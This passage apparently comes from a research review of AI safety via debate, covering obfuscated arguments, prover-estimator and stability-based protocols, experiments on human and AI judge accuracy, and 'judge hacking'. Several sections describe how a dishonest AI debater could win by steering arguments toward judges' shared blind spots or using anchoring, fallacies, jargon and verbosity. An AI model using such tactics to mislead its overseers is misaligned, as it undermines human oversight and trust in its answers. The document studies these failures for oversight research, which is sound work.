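Bob can do no better than challenge a step at random, so he has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the flaw. Suppose the judge begins by thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, and always rules correctly on the step Bob picks. A sound argument always survives the challenge, and a flawed one survives 99 per cent of the time. The probability that a surviving argument is sound is therefore

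0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25 per cent.

The judge has learned almost nothing from the challenge. By contrast, in the earlier example of Shah's standard, where the opponent found 90 per cent of the flaws, surviving a challenge raised the probability to 83 per cent, even with a judge who made mistakes. If Bob kept challenging different steps of Alice's argument, 95 of the 100 would have to hold up before the judge could be 95 per cent sure, so the judge might as well read the whole argument.

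A true argument of the same length looks the same to the judge. Alice says every step is sound, Bob says there must be a mistake somewhere, and the step they check turns out to be correct. Ruling for Alice whenever Bob fails to find a flaw would reward obfuscation, but ruling for Bob in those cases would mean rejecting every long argument, including the true ones.

A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step but might fail, because an experienced physicist may have only a feeling that one approach to a problem is messy and another is clean. Another reader suggested having both sides write out their arguments in full. This works if the arguments are short enough, and doubly-efficient debate does something similar, but this approach gives up on judging a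 huge argument by following one path through it.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the false step and only has to say how likely each step is to be true. Alice, the prover, decides which step to examine. The debate proceeds as follows:

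1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A fixed rule works out what these new probabilities imply about the claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
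5. Alice chooses a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, the judge decides the final subclaim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict, and in which direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest Alice who finally exposes Bob's error more than recovers her earlier losses. Alice may also receive a small reward at the start, and her chance of getting it rises with the probability Bob assigns to her answer.

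Suppose Alice uses the flawed 100-step argument to defend a wrong answer of "yes". Bob gives "yes" a probability of zero, so she does not get the starting reward. She divides the argument into ten blocks of ten steps. Bob says that exactly one block contains a mistake and gives each block a 90 per cent chance of being sound. This is consistent with his first answer, because the conclusion needs all ten blocks to be sound. Alice picks a block, and Bob gives each step in it a 99 per cent chance of being true, which is also consistent with his earlier answers.

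Alice now picks a step and predicts that 99 per cent is too low. In 99 cases out of 100, the step is true and she gains 0.01. In the other case it is false and she loses 0.99. Her average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Predicting that the figure is too high does no better. Alice's false argument earns her nothing on average, although Bob never finds the mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two general results. An honest Alice who knows the answers to all her subclaims, and whose argument is not too fragile, can expect at least a certain minimum reward whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to that minimum times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. If she is right 70 per cent of the time, she gets at most about 70 per cent of the minimum against that strategy, so she does best by being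 right. The second result holds even if her arguments are fragile or obfuscated.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but does not give developers a practical way to find him, because it constructs his probabilities by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers, which nobody has. Training would have to find a good Bob another way, and he would need to adapt to Alice's current strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

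Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of subclaims he considers at once. The bound on his computation includes *q* × 8^*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so a real debate would have to divide claims into fewer parts than the ten blocks above.

The debaters must also be similar in knowledge and ability. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plainer account of the protocol, a reader asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the theory assumes both can draw on the same knowledge. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could find arguments Bob could not counter.

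### Stable and unstable arguments

The method that protects Bob against a false argument also lets him attack a true one. Suppose all 100 of Alice's steps are true. A dishonest Bob can claim that one is false and give each a 99 per cent chance of being true. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each step, so Alice gains only 0.01 when the judge checks a step.

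Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability *ρε* of changing, however the errors are related. When *ρ* is small, small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 66 of 99 studies do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. To deny the conclusion completely, Bob must put the average chance that a favourable study is wrong at 26 per cent or more. If all 66 are in fact sound, Alice can choose one of the studies he doubts most and gain at least 0.26. Here *ρ* is about 4.

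*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses published papers to describe a case where only 50 of 99 studies are favourable. One bad study would be enough to overturn that majority.

| Argument | Fewest errors that overturn it | Chance that a random check finds one |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 100 steps must be true | 1 | 1% |
| 50 of 99 studies are favourable | 1 | 2% |
| 66 of 99 studies are favourable | 17 | 26% |

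*The last column assumes the fewest errors that would overturn the argument, and a check of one step or favourable study.*

Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrate stability with an argument in which 90 per cent confidence in each subclaim justifies 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion. Three independent witnesses who are each right 90 per cent of the time can support such an argument if it needs only two of them to be right, because at least two will be right about 97 per cent of the time. All three will be right only 73 per cent of the time, so an argument that needs all of them is weaker than any one witness.

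Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an argument stable by collecting enough independent evidence for each claim, but their protocol does not check whether the evidence is independent. Evidence that shares a source adds much less, just as several witnesses add much less if they all heard the story from the same person. A developer who relies on this technique needs another way to establish independence, or the guarantee against false arguments may fail.

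Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think the result should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the protocol did not solve her original examples. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and need all their steps, and she pointed out that the stability assumption excludes these.

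She also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. It is an open question how often this is possible. It should be easier for a claim about what most studies show than for a claim that an AI system will never send data outside a company's network. A single route out would make the second claim false, so an argument that rules out the routes one by one needs every step to be correct. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded in 2020 that many important decisions cannot be based on arguments small enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

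Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters give machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Neither method would cover arguments that depend on every step but that nobody can write in Lean.

### A protocol that rejects fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* makes stability one of the rules. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates *ρ* from her answers and the rule for combining them, and Alice loses immediately if it exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with weights based on how the conclusion depends on each, and the debate continues there. The judge decides whether the final subclaim is true, and Alice loses if her answer was wrong.

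Bob never has to know which subclaim is false. If Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ, where *d* is the number of times the debaters divide a claim. With a limit *ρ* of 4 and three divisions, her chance of losing is at least 1 in 64, so 191 separate debates would give at least a 95 per cent chance of catching her. If each claim rested on 99 others, the full tree would have 970,299 final subclaims after three divisions.

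An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses if the judge makes no mistakes. But one loss in 191 debates is enough to reject her answer, so even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly rejected 1 per cent of true final subclaims, and these errors were independent, she would win all 191 debates only about 15 per cent of the time.

The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee applies to each question, while the earlier one applies only on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, so Bob no longer needs a strategy that fits Alice's. According to the paper, this should make training easier.

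The new protocol does not relax the stability assumption and covers exactly the same class of problems. The paper also proves that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If even the best way of dividing an argument has a value of at least *ρ* at every level, Bob and the judge together need a number of human judgments proportional to *ρ*ᵈ. For the 100-step argument, with ten blocks of ten steps, *ρ* is 10 and *d* is 2, so the number of judgments is proportional to 100, the total number of steps.

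This limit applies when the protocol treats human judgment as a black box, which it can query but not look inside. In other areas of complexity theory, researchers have found much stronger protocols by using the internal structure of whatever the protocol queries. The paper describes this as implausible for people, because it would essentially require reading the code behind human judgment. It leaves open whether some weaker assumption about human judgment would help.

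### Which kind of plausibility a judge can still use

A judge who accepts an argument because every step sounds right has no protection against obfuscation. Judging which side is more plausible is little better if the judge relies on seeing a random attack fail, since one failed attack on the 100-step argument raises the judge's confidence in it only from 50 to 50.25 per cent.

Stated probabilities can still be accurate, as long as the conclusion has its own. Bob gives every step of the false argument a probability of 99 per cent and the conclusion zero, and all of these figures are justified. A judge who rated only the steps would be right about each one but would not know that the argument had failed.

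Comparative plausibility becomes useful again when an argument is stable. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that all 66 favourable drug studies are sound or that 17 of them are wrong. If ten studies chosen at random hold up, the judge can be more than 95 per cent sure that the majority is real, whereas the 100-step argument needed 95 checks. The judge need not understand the other 56 studies, but must know how many could be wrong before the conclusion failed. The proofs assume this knowledge, because they assume that everyone agrees from the start on how the subclaims combine.

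## How often non-expert people pick the right side, and what misleads them

Most of the protocols in the theory tolerate few mistakes by the judge, and some of the proofs assume none. Since 2022, several research groups have measured how often people pick the right side in debates about questions with known answers. The judge usually chooses between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy ranges from just over 50 per cent to 84 per cent, and much of the difference seems to come from what the judge lacked.

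### Judges who have not read the text

In the earliest experiments, judges lacked the time to read the whole text. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long passages, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Then 194 online workers chose between the answers, with 90 seconds' access to the passage. They had the passage alone for some questions, the passage and short quotations picked out by the writers for others, and the passage, quotations and arguments for the rest. Workers were most accurate when they had the quotations without the arguments, and adding the arguments did not help.

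The writers in that experiment never answered each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, allowed up to five minutes for each judgment, and used 16 judges who had done well in a trial. When judges saw only the passage and quotations, they were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent, and abstained on the rest. When they also saw both rounds of argument, they were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

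Michael and colleagues got a better result with a different design. Their judges never saw the story, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges picked the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. Some of the questions were ambiguous or faulty, so the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5 per cent. The debaters quoted 3.5 per cent of the story on average.

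These results are compatible because the two experiments made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the relevant quotations, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two advocates are better than one. Nobody in the later experiment judged from the quotations alone, so some of the 84 per cent may be due to the quotations rather than the arguments about them.

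Debate's advantage over consultancy came from catching liars. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of the human experts, judges did about equally well with debate (78 per cent) and consultancy (80 per cent). GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74 per cent when it defended the right one. More recent models argue much better, so this part of the experiment is weak evidence about current systems.

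The researchers also reviewed the roughly 24 debates that judges got wrong and noted what had happened in each. One debate could have several problems.

- In 46 per cent, the honest debater failed to present important evidence.
- In 38 per cent, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater.
- In 29 per cent, the dishonest debater played to a false intuition of the judge's.
- In 25 per cent, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other.
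- In 17 per cent, the judge misread the question.

Better debaters might remove the most common problem, though the dishonest side would presumably improve too. Several of the other problems are failures of attention, and requiring judges to hear at least one reply would prevent some of them.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment, in which AI models debated about a text that the judge could not see. According to Carro and colleagues, debate substantially helped human judges and also helped weaker AI judges. Making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy further, as one would expect if true answers are easier to defend.

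Judges start with no opinion about a hidden story, an advantage that few real questions share. In 91 per cent of the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, the judge began by giving each answer a probability of between 45 and 55 per cent. The researchers noted that they had not tested debate on people with strong existing views.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with differing beliefs about COVID-19 and compared debate with consultancy. They chose 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers and that a non-expert would find hard to assess. Carro and colleagues report that people gained less from debate in that experiment than in their own, although the judges in Carro's experiment had more room to improve.

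Most people had heard a great deal about COVID-19 before they took part. Carro and colleagues wanted subjects on which people had an opinion but little knowledge, so they chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, black-hole images and very fast supercomputers. They recruited people online and kept 507 responses. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that scientists have made mirror-image versions of biological molecules, or that they have not. About half in each condition believed the false statement.

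The participants then answered a more specific question, such as whether experts are already worried about the risks of mirror-image organisms. The false answer always fitted the false general statement, so anyone who believed that statement had a reason to choose it. Participants then read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and answered again. In one condition, the final question was about a related point that the debate had not covered. Two other conditions added a group discussion, either with other people or with two AI models.

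| Condition | Right before | Right at the end | Right at the end, among those with the false general belief |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 34.4% |
| Debate, same question | 41.3% | 57.6% | 44.4% |
| Debate, related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 47.9% |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 62.2% | 48.0% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% | 41.7% |
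| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 41.7% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 44.4% |

*The voting rows count groups rather than people. Their last column covers groups in which most members held the false general belief.*

The main result is that the share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again. A rise that large would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = 0.028). Nineteen people changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. In consultancy, 16 of 80 people changed to the right answer and 18 changed to the wrong one.

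Debate corrected more people than it misled, but 57.6 per cent is not far above guessing. Of the 92 people, 53 answered correctly, and guessing would give 46 on average. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 67 per cent, so it includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Guessing would produce at least 53 right answers about 9 per cent of the time.

The people in the debate condition also started about ten points lower than those in consultancy. Their final scores were about nine points higher, but with groups this small, that difference could be chance. The evidence for debate therefore comes from how judges changed their minds rather than from their final accuracy.

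Consultancy also raised participants' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. In debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too. Hearing one fluent expert seems to have made people surer of whatever they ended up believing.

Accuracy on the specific question rose most among people who began with the false general belief, from 20 to 44.4 per cent. Among those who began with the true belief, it rose from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent. Neither change is statistically significant by itself. After the debate, people who started with the false belief were still wrong more often than right, and the same was true in every condition.

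This resembles a mild version of Hobbhahn's "flawed physics" case, where the judge's own theory is mistaken. The participants had only a weak belief about an unfamiliar fact, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever flown, and the honest debater's three short turns corrected it for some of them but not for most. Someone with a lifelong commitment to a theory would presumably be harder to persuade, although a longer debate might help.

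Carro and colleagues used the related question to find out whether people had learned something about the subject or had only picked a winner. For example, a person might read the debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then be asked whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had concluded that supersonic airliners existed should also get this right. The final score on the related question was 58.4 per cent, almost the same as on the original question, which suggests that the benefit carried over. But this score was not significantly better than chance, and the difference between the two conditions was uncertain by about 14 points either way.

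### Confident verdicts and groups of judges

A developer might improve on these figures by using only the verdicts judges are sure about. Carro and colleagues pooled the answers people gave after reading a debate and before any discussion, and found that 61.3 per cent were right. Accuracy was 74 per cent among answers with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy only to 75 per cent and left just 27.6 per cent of the answers.

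Michael and colleagues found a similar limit. Judges who were at least 95 per cent sure after a debate between people were right 88 per cent of the time. On the probabilistic view of plausibility, a judge who reports 95 per cent confidence should be right 95 per cent of the time. Judges of these debates who were less than 90 per cent sure tended to be more accurate than they claimed.

Another approach is to ask several people. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted, without running a separate experiment on voting. A majority vote was right in 45 groups. When more confident members had more weight, the vote was right in 47 groups, or 65.3 per cent. This is the highest accuracy in the experiment, but only two groups better than simple majority voting.

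Voting makes a group more accurate only if its members are right more often than not. The majority of three independent judges is right about 65 per cent of the time if each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, but only about 35 per cent of the time if each is right 40 per cent of the time. The results fit this pattern, as the weighted vote was right 86.1 per cent of the time when most members had started with the true general belief and 44.4 per cent of the time when most had started with the false one. A developer therefore needs to know something about the jurors' beliefs before relying on their vote, which is hard when nobody knows the answer.

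As in consultancy, discussion made people more confident but not more accurate. People who joined a discussion of three to ten minutes were right 63.0 per cent of the time after reading the debate and 62.2 per cent after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion with two AI models, one on each side, raised accuracy by about three points, which could be chance.

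### How AI judges compare

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Three other commercial models changed little.

The paper's title says that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. That claim is about improvement, not final accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 was still right much more often after a debate than the human judges. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could lose accuracy if a false argument persuaded them.

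To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed models to hold either the true or the false general statement. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its assigned belief, with accuracy rising from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent when the belief was true and falling from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent with the false belief. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told a model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

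Larger panels of AI judges were not reliably better than small ones, but mixing different models seemed to help. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while judges who were wrong and outnumbered switched to the right answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed models, these figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different invented background, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the backgrounds.

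### Style of argument

The debaters in these experiments were trying to win, but they had no instructions to exploit particular weaknesses in the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side exploits such weaknesses, using four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants, who had not read the story, used six speeches to decide who was guilty.

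Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, in which either the right or the wrong side used one of four styles:

- *anchoring*, which keeps bringing the argument back to the facts presented at the start
- *fallacies*, or faulty reasoning that a reader may overlook
- *jargon*, or technical and legal language that adds no information
- *verbosity*, or more words and detail than the argument needs

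After exclusions, 369 people each judged one debate. Across the four styles, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used one (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues gave the styles equally often to the side accusing the real culprit and to the other side, so this shift does not measure whether verdicts became more or less accurate.

Anchoring moved verdicts by 9.2 points, fallacies by 7.1, jargon by 7.2 and verbosity by 11.1. None of these effects was statistically significant alone, because only about 75 people saw each style. The experiment therefore supports only the general conclusion that these ways of arguing can sway a verdict. It does not show that jargon in particular misleads judges, or that any of the four styles is worse than the others.

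The raw figures suggest that the styles helped only the second speaker. People chose the first speaker 70.8 per cent of the time in ordinary debates, 66.9 per cent when the first speaker used one of the styles, and 49.7 per cent when the second speaker did. The 8.6-point effect is half the difference between the last two figures. Only 72 people judged an ordinary debate, so the comparison with those debates is rough.

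The way Liu and colleagues selected the altered debates affects how far the result applies to debate in general. They first tried each altered debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise, they generated a new version. This is a reasonable way to find out whether effective manipulation is possible, but the average debater who used more jargon would probably have a smaller effect.

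The researchers also rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent could not point out that an argument was fallacious or that a technical term added nothing. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent can do this. The experiment shows that human judges often fail to discount these styles by themselves, but it did not test how well they would do after a good reply.

Being alert to bias did little to protect participants. Only 30 per cent of those who read an altered debate correctly identified the altered side. This group chose the altered side less often than the other readers of altered debates did (48 against 63 per cent), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Suspicion was also unreliable, since 49 per cent of people who read an ordinary debate reported noticing bias in it. Neither experience of judging debates nor familiarity with the particular bias made a reliable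 difference.

Even people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, whereas confident judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were more reliable. The choice of suspects may partly explain the difference. For the wrong answer, Liu and colleagues picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery had most often thought guilty. When most people find the wrong answer the most convincing, confidence may reflect its appeal.

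### Speaking order and physical evidence

Judges found the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent of the time when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the gap was wider, at 75 against 32 per cent. An advantage this large would matter more than any of the four styles. Carro and colleagues guarded against the opposite effect, an advantage for the second speaker.

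However, Liu and colleagues kept the same speaking order in every version of a story. The debater accusing the real culprit always spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and always second in the other two. Among people who explained their verdicts, 72 per cent were right about the quarterback and 66 per cent about the necklace, compared with 51 and 29 per cent for the other stories. Judges may have favoured the first speaker, or the quarterback and necklace mysteries may have been easier. With only four stories, the experiment cannot separate these explanations, but running each debate in both orders could.

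The same problem makes it hard to tell whether judges would do better by looking for physical evidence and ignoring speculation about people's motives or behaviour. Of the people who explained their verdict, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, and the rest were right 46 per cent of the time. But 53 of the 56 people who relied on physical evidence were judging the quarterback or the necklace, the two stories that people found easiest.

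Judges who relied on physical evidence did much better than the others in one of those two stories and slightly worse in the other. The solution to the necklace mystery depends on the marks that a guest's pointed heels left in a thick carpet. Another suspect, a colonel, wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85 per cent of the time. The others were right only 25 per cent of the time, and many of them went wrong because they thought the colonel could have hidden the necklace in a pocket. In the quarterback story, those who relied on physical evidence were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the others.

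The necklace story shows how a judge can understand every word of a debate and still choose wrongly. A judge who knows what heels, carpets and pockets are may still not see that marks in the carpet are evidence that someone was in a particular place, while large pockets show only that the colonel could have carried the necklace away. This ability to tell whether a point matters was the strongest part of the critics' case for understanding. Relying on physical evidence did not protect people from the altered styles either. Those who relied on it sided with the altered speaker 69 per cent of the time, about as often as everyone else.

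### Few tests of missing concepts

Nearly all of these judges lacked information but could understand the answer once someone gave it to them. Michael and colleagues say it is unclear how their result would apply to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill.

Carro and colleagues came closest to testing a concept gap, because many of their participants had probably never heard of mirror-image molecules or exascale computing. But the survey explained each idea in a sentence or two, and the questions mostly asked whether something had happened. A person can decide whether experts are worried about mirror-image organisms without understanding why a cell would treat a mirror-image protein differently. The researchers call the questions structurally simple and say they wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

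The jargon in the detective debates does not test whether judges can evaluate concepts they don't understand. Liu and colleagues used jargon that carried no extra meaning, so a judge lost nothing by failing to understand it. In a debate about quantum computing or category theory, the whole argument may depend on the unfamiliar terms, and a judge who skipped them could miss the point that decides the verdict.

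A direct test would give the same debates to people who had studied the relevant concepts and people who had not, without telling either group the answer, and record whether each debate's final subclaim used those concepts. If the untrained judges did nearly as well as the trained ones, this would support Shah's view that an opponent can reduce the dispute to something untrained judges can check. If the untrained judges did well only when the final subclaim was in ordinary language, debaters would have to reach such a subclaim every time, and experimenters could count how often they do.

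## How errors in verdicts affect the training of AI systems

The judge's accuracy is the main concern when someone uses a debate to make one decision, but the kind of mistakes the judge makes also matters when a developer uses verdicts as rewards. Training makes debaters more likely to repeat whatever won, so any mistake that a debater can cause on purpose will become more common.

Suppose one judge is right only 60 per cent of the time, but her mistakes are random and the debaters cannot influence them. An honest debater beats a dishonest one in 60 debates out of 100, so training still favours honesty, although it needs many debates. A second judge is right 95 per cent of the time. He gets 99 per cent of ordinary questions right, but he is always wrong about one type of question, which comes up in 4 per cent of debates. If dishonest debaters learn to turn half of all debates into disputes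 of that type, he will be right slightly less than half the time, and training will start to favour dishonesty.

### What a larger jury can correct

If 101 judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 98 per cent of the time, because the individual mistakes mostly cancel out.

Now suppose the judges still average 60 per cent but share a blind spot. Each is right 70 per cent of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20 per cent of the time on the rest. A majority of 101 judges is almost always right about the easier questions and almost never right about the others, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time overall, and adding more judges will not raise that figure. On the blind-spot questions, the jury does worse than a single judge, who is right one time in five. If training steers every debate towards those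 questions, the jury will reward the dishonest debater almost every time.

People often make the same mistakes. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, attributes systematic error to people's prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots. Liu and colleagues found that the manipulative styles they tested moved verdicts towards whichever side used them, so a debater trained on such verdicts could learn to use those styles.

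### Judge hacking

Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for when a debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the AI Security Institute, discussed the problem in a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* He compared the judge to an employer who can monitor only part of a more capable employee's work, and argued that debaters can steer their arguments towards the judge's blind spots. Carro and colleagues say that Voudouris, Witte and Akata make a similar case in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) and call urgently for solutions. In recursive protocols, debaters repeatedly split a claim into smaller ones.

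Splitting a claim gives a dishonest debater a way to choose where the judge will make a mistake. Suppose the debate is about a patient who has tested positive for a rare disease. The dishonest debater says the patient almost certainly has it, and supports this with four statements:

1. One person in 1,000 has the disease.
2. The test detects 99 per cent of cases.
3. Five per cent of healthy people also test positive.
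4. A positive result therefore means that the patient almost certainly has the disease.

Only the last statement is false, so the honest debater has to attack it. But many people find that statement convincing, because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget how rare the disease is. The verdict may therefore be wrong even though the honest debater has found the flaw and the judge knows what every word means.

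The honest debater can do better by presenting the same facts as counts of people. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 4,995 test positive. Only 99 of the 5,094 people who test positive have the disease, which is about 2 per cent. A judge who would have accepted the fourth statement can check this with simple arithmetic. But the protocol has to allow such a reply. If the honest debater can only point to a step, as in the protocols that ask a judge to check one gate of a circuit, the judge will have to evaluate the misleading version.

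Irving therefore distinguishes the full procedure a developer would like to run from the debate that makes it practical. The full procedure might consult people about every part of an argument, which would take far too long, so a debate skips most of the steps. Designing the full procedure includes deciding whether debaters can make counterarguments, when they consult a person and how developers train the judges. If the full procedure would accept the false statement about the test, a debate that reproduces its answer perfectly will accept the statement too.

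Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy but warns that they can amplify a bias their members share. Ideally, jurors would have different blind spots. In the example of 101 judges, if each judge were weak on a different fifth of the questions, about 80 of them would be reliable on any given question, and the majority would again be right at least 98 per cent of the time. A debater would have to find an argument that misled most jurors at once. But recruiting people from different professions would not help much with the medical test if most of them made the same mistake about rare diseases.

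Discussion can also make jurors less independent. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. In panels where most members had started with the true belief, it fell from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8 per cent of the time when they had to agree, compared with 25.1 per cent when they did not have to. But discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for claims that the whole panel would get wrong, so the experiment did not test whether a mixed panel can resist judge hacking.

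### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

Researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge, because they can then run thousands of debates and compare the verdicts with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024 with questions about mathematics, coding, logic, images, and texts that the judge could not see. Debate did better than consultancy, but when the judge could see all the material, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. Carro and colleagues note that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. The models in Kenton's experiment are now old, and the experiment matters mainly because later researchers tried to explain its mixed result.

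*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers one explanation. A model called the proposer wrote an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge then decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own answer, with no critic. No model had to defend an answer it judged wrong, so this was a fairer comparison than the original form of consultancy. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid.

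| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

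*The last column is in points out of 100, on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two changes could be chance.*

The judge's ability to solve the problem does not explain these results. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and benefited greatly, while gpt-oss-20B could solve more than half of its problems and did not. According to the paper, a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

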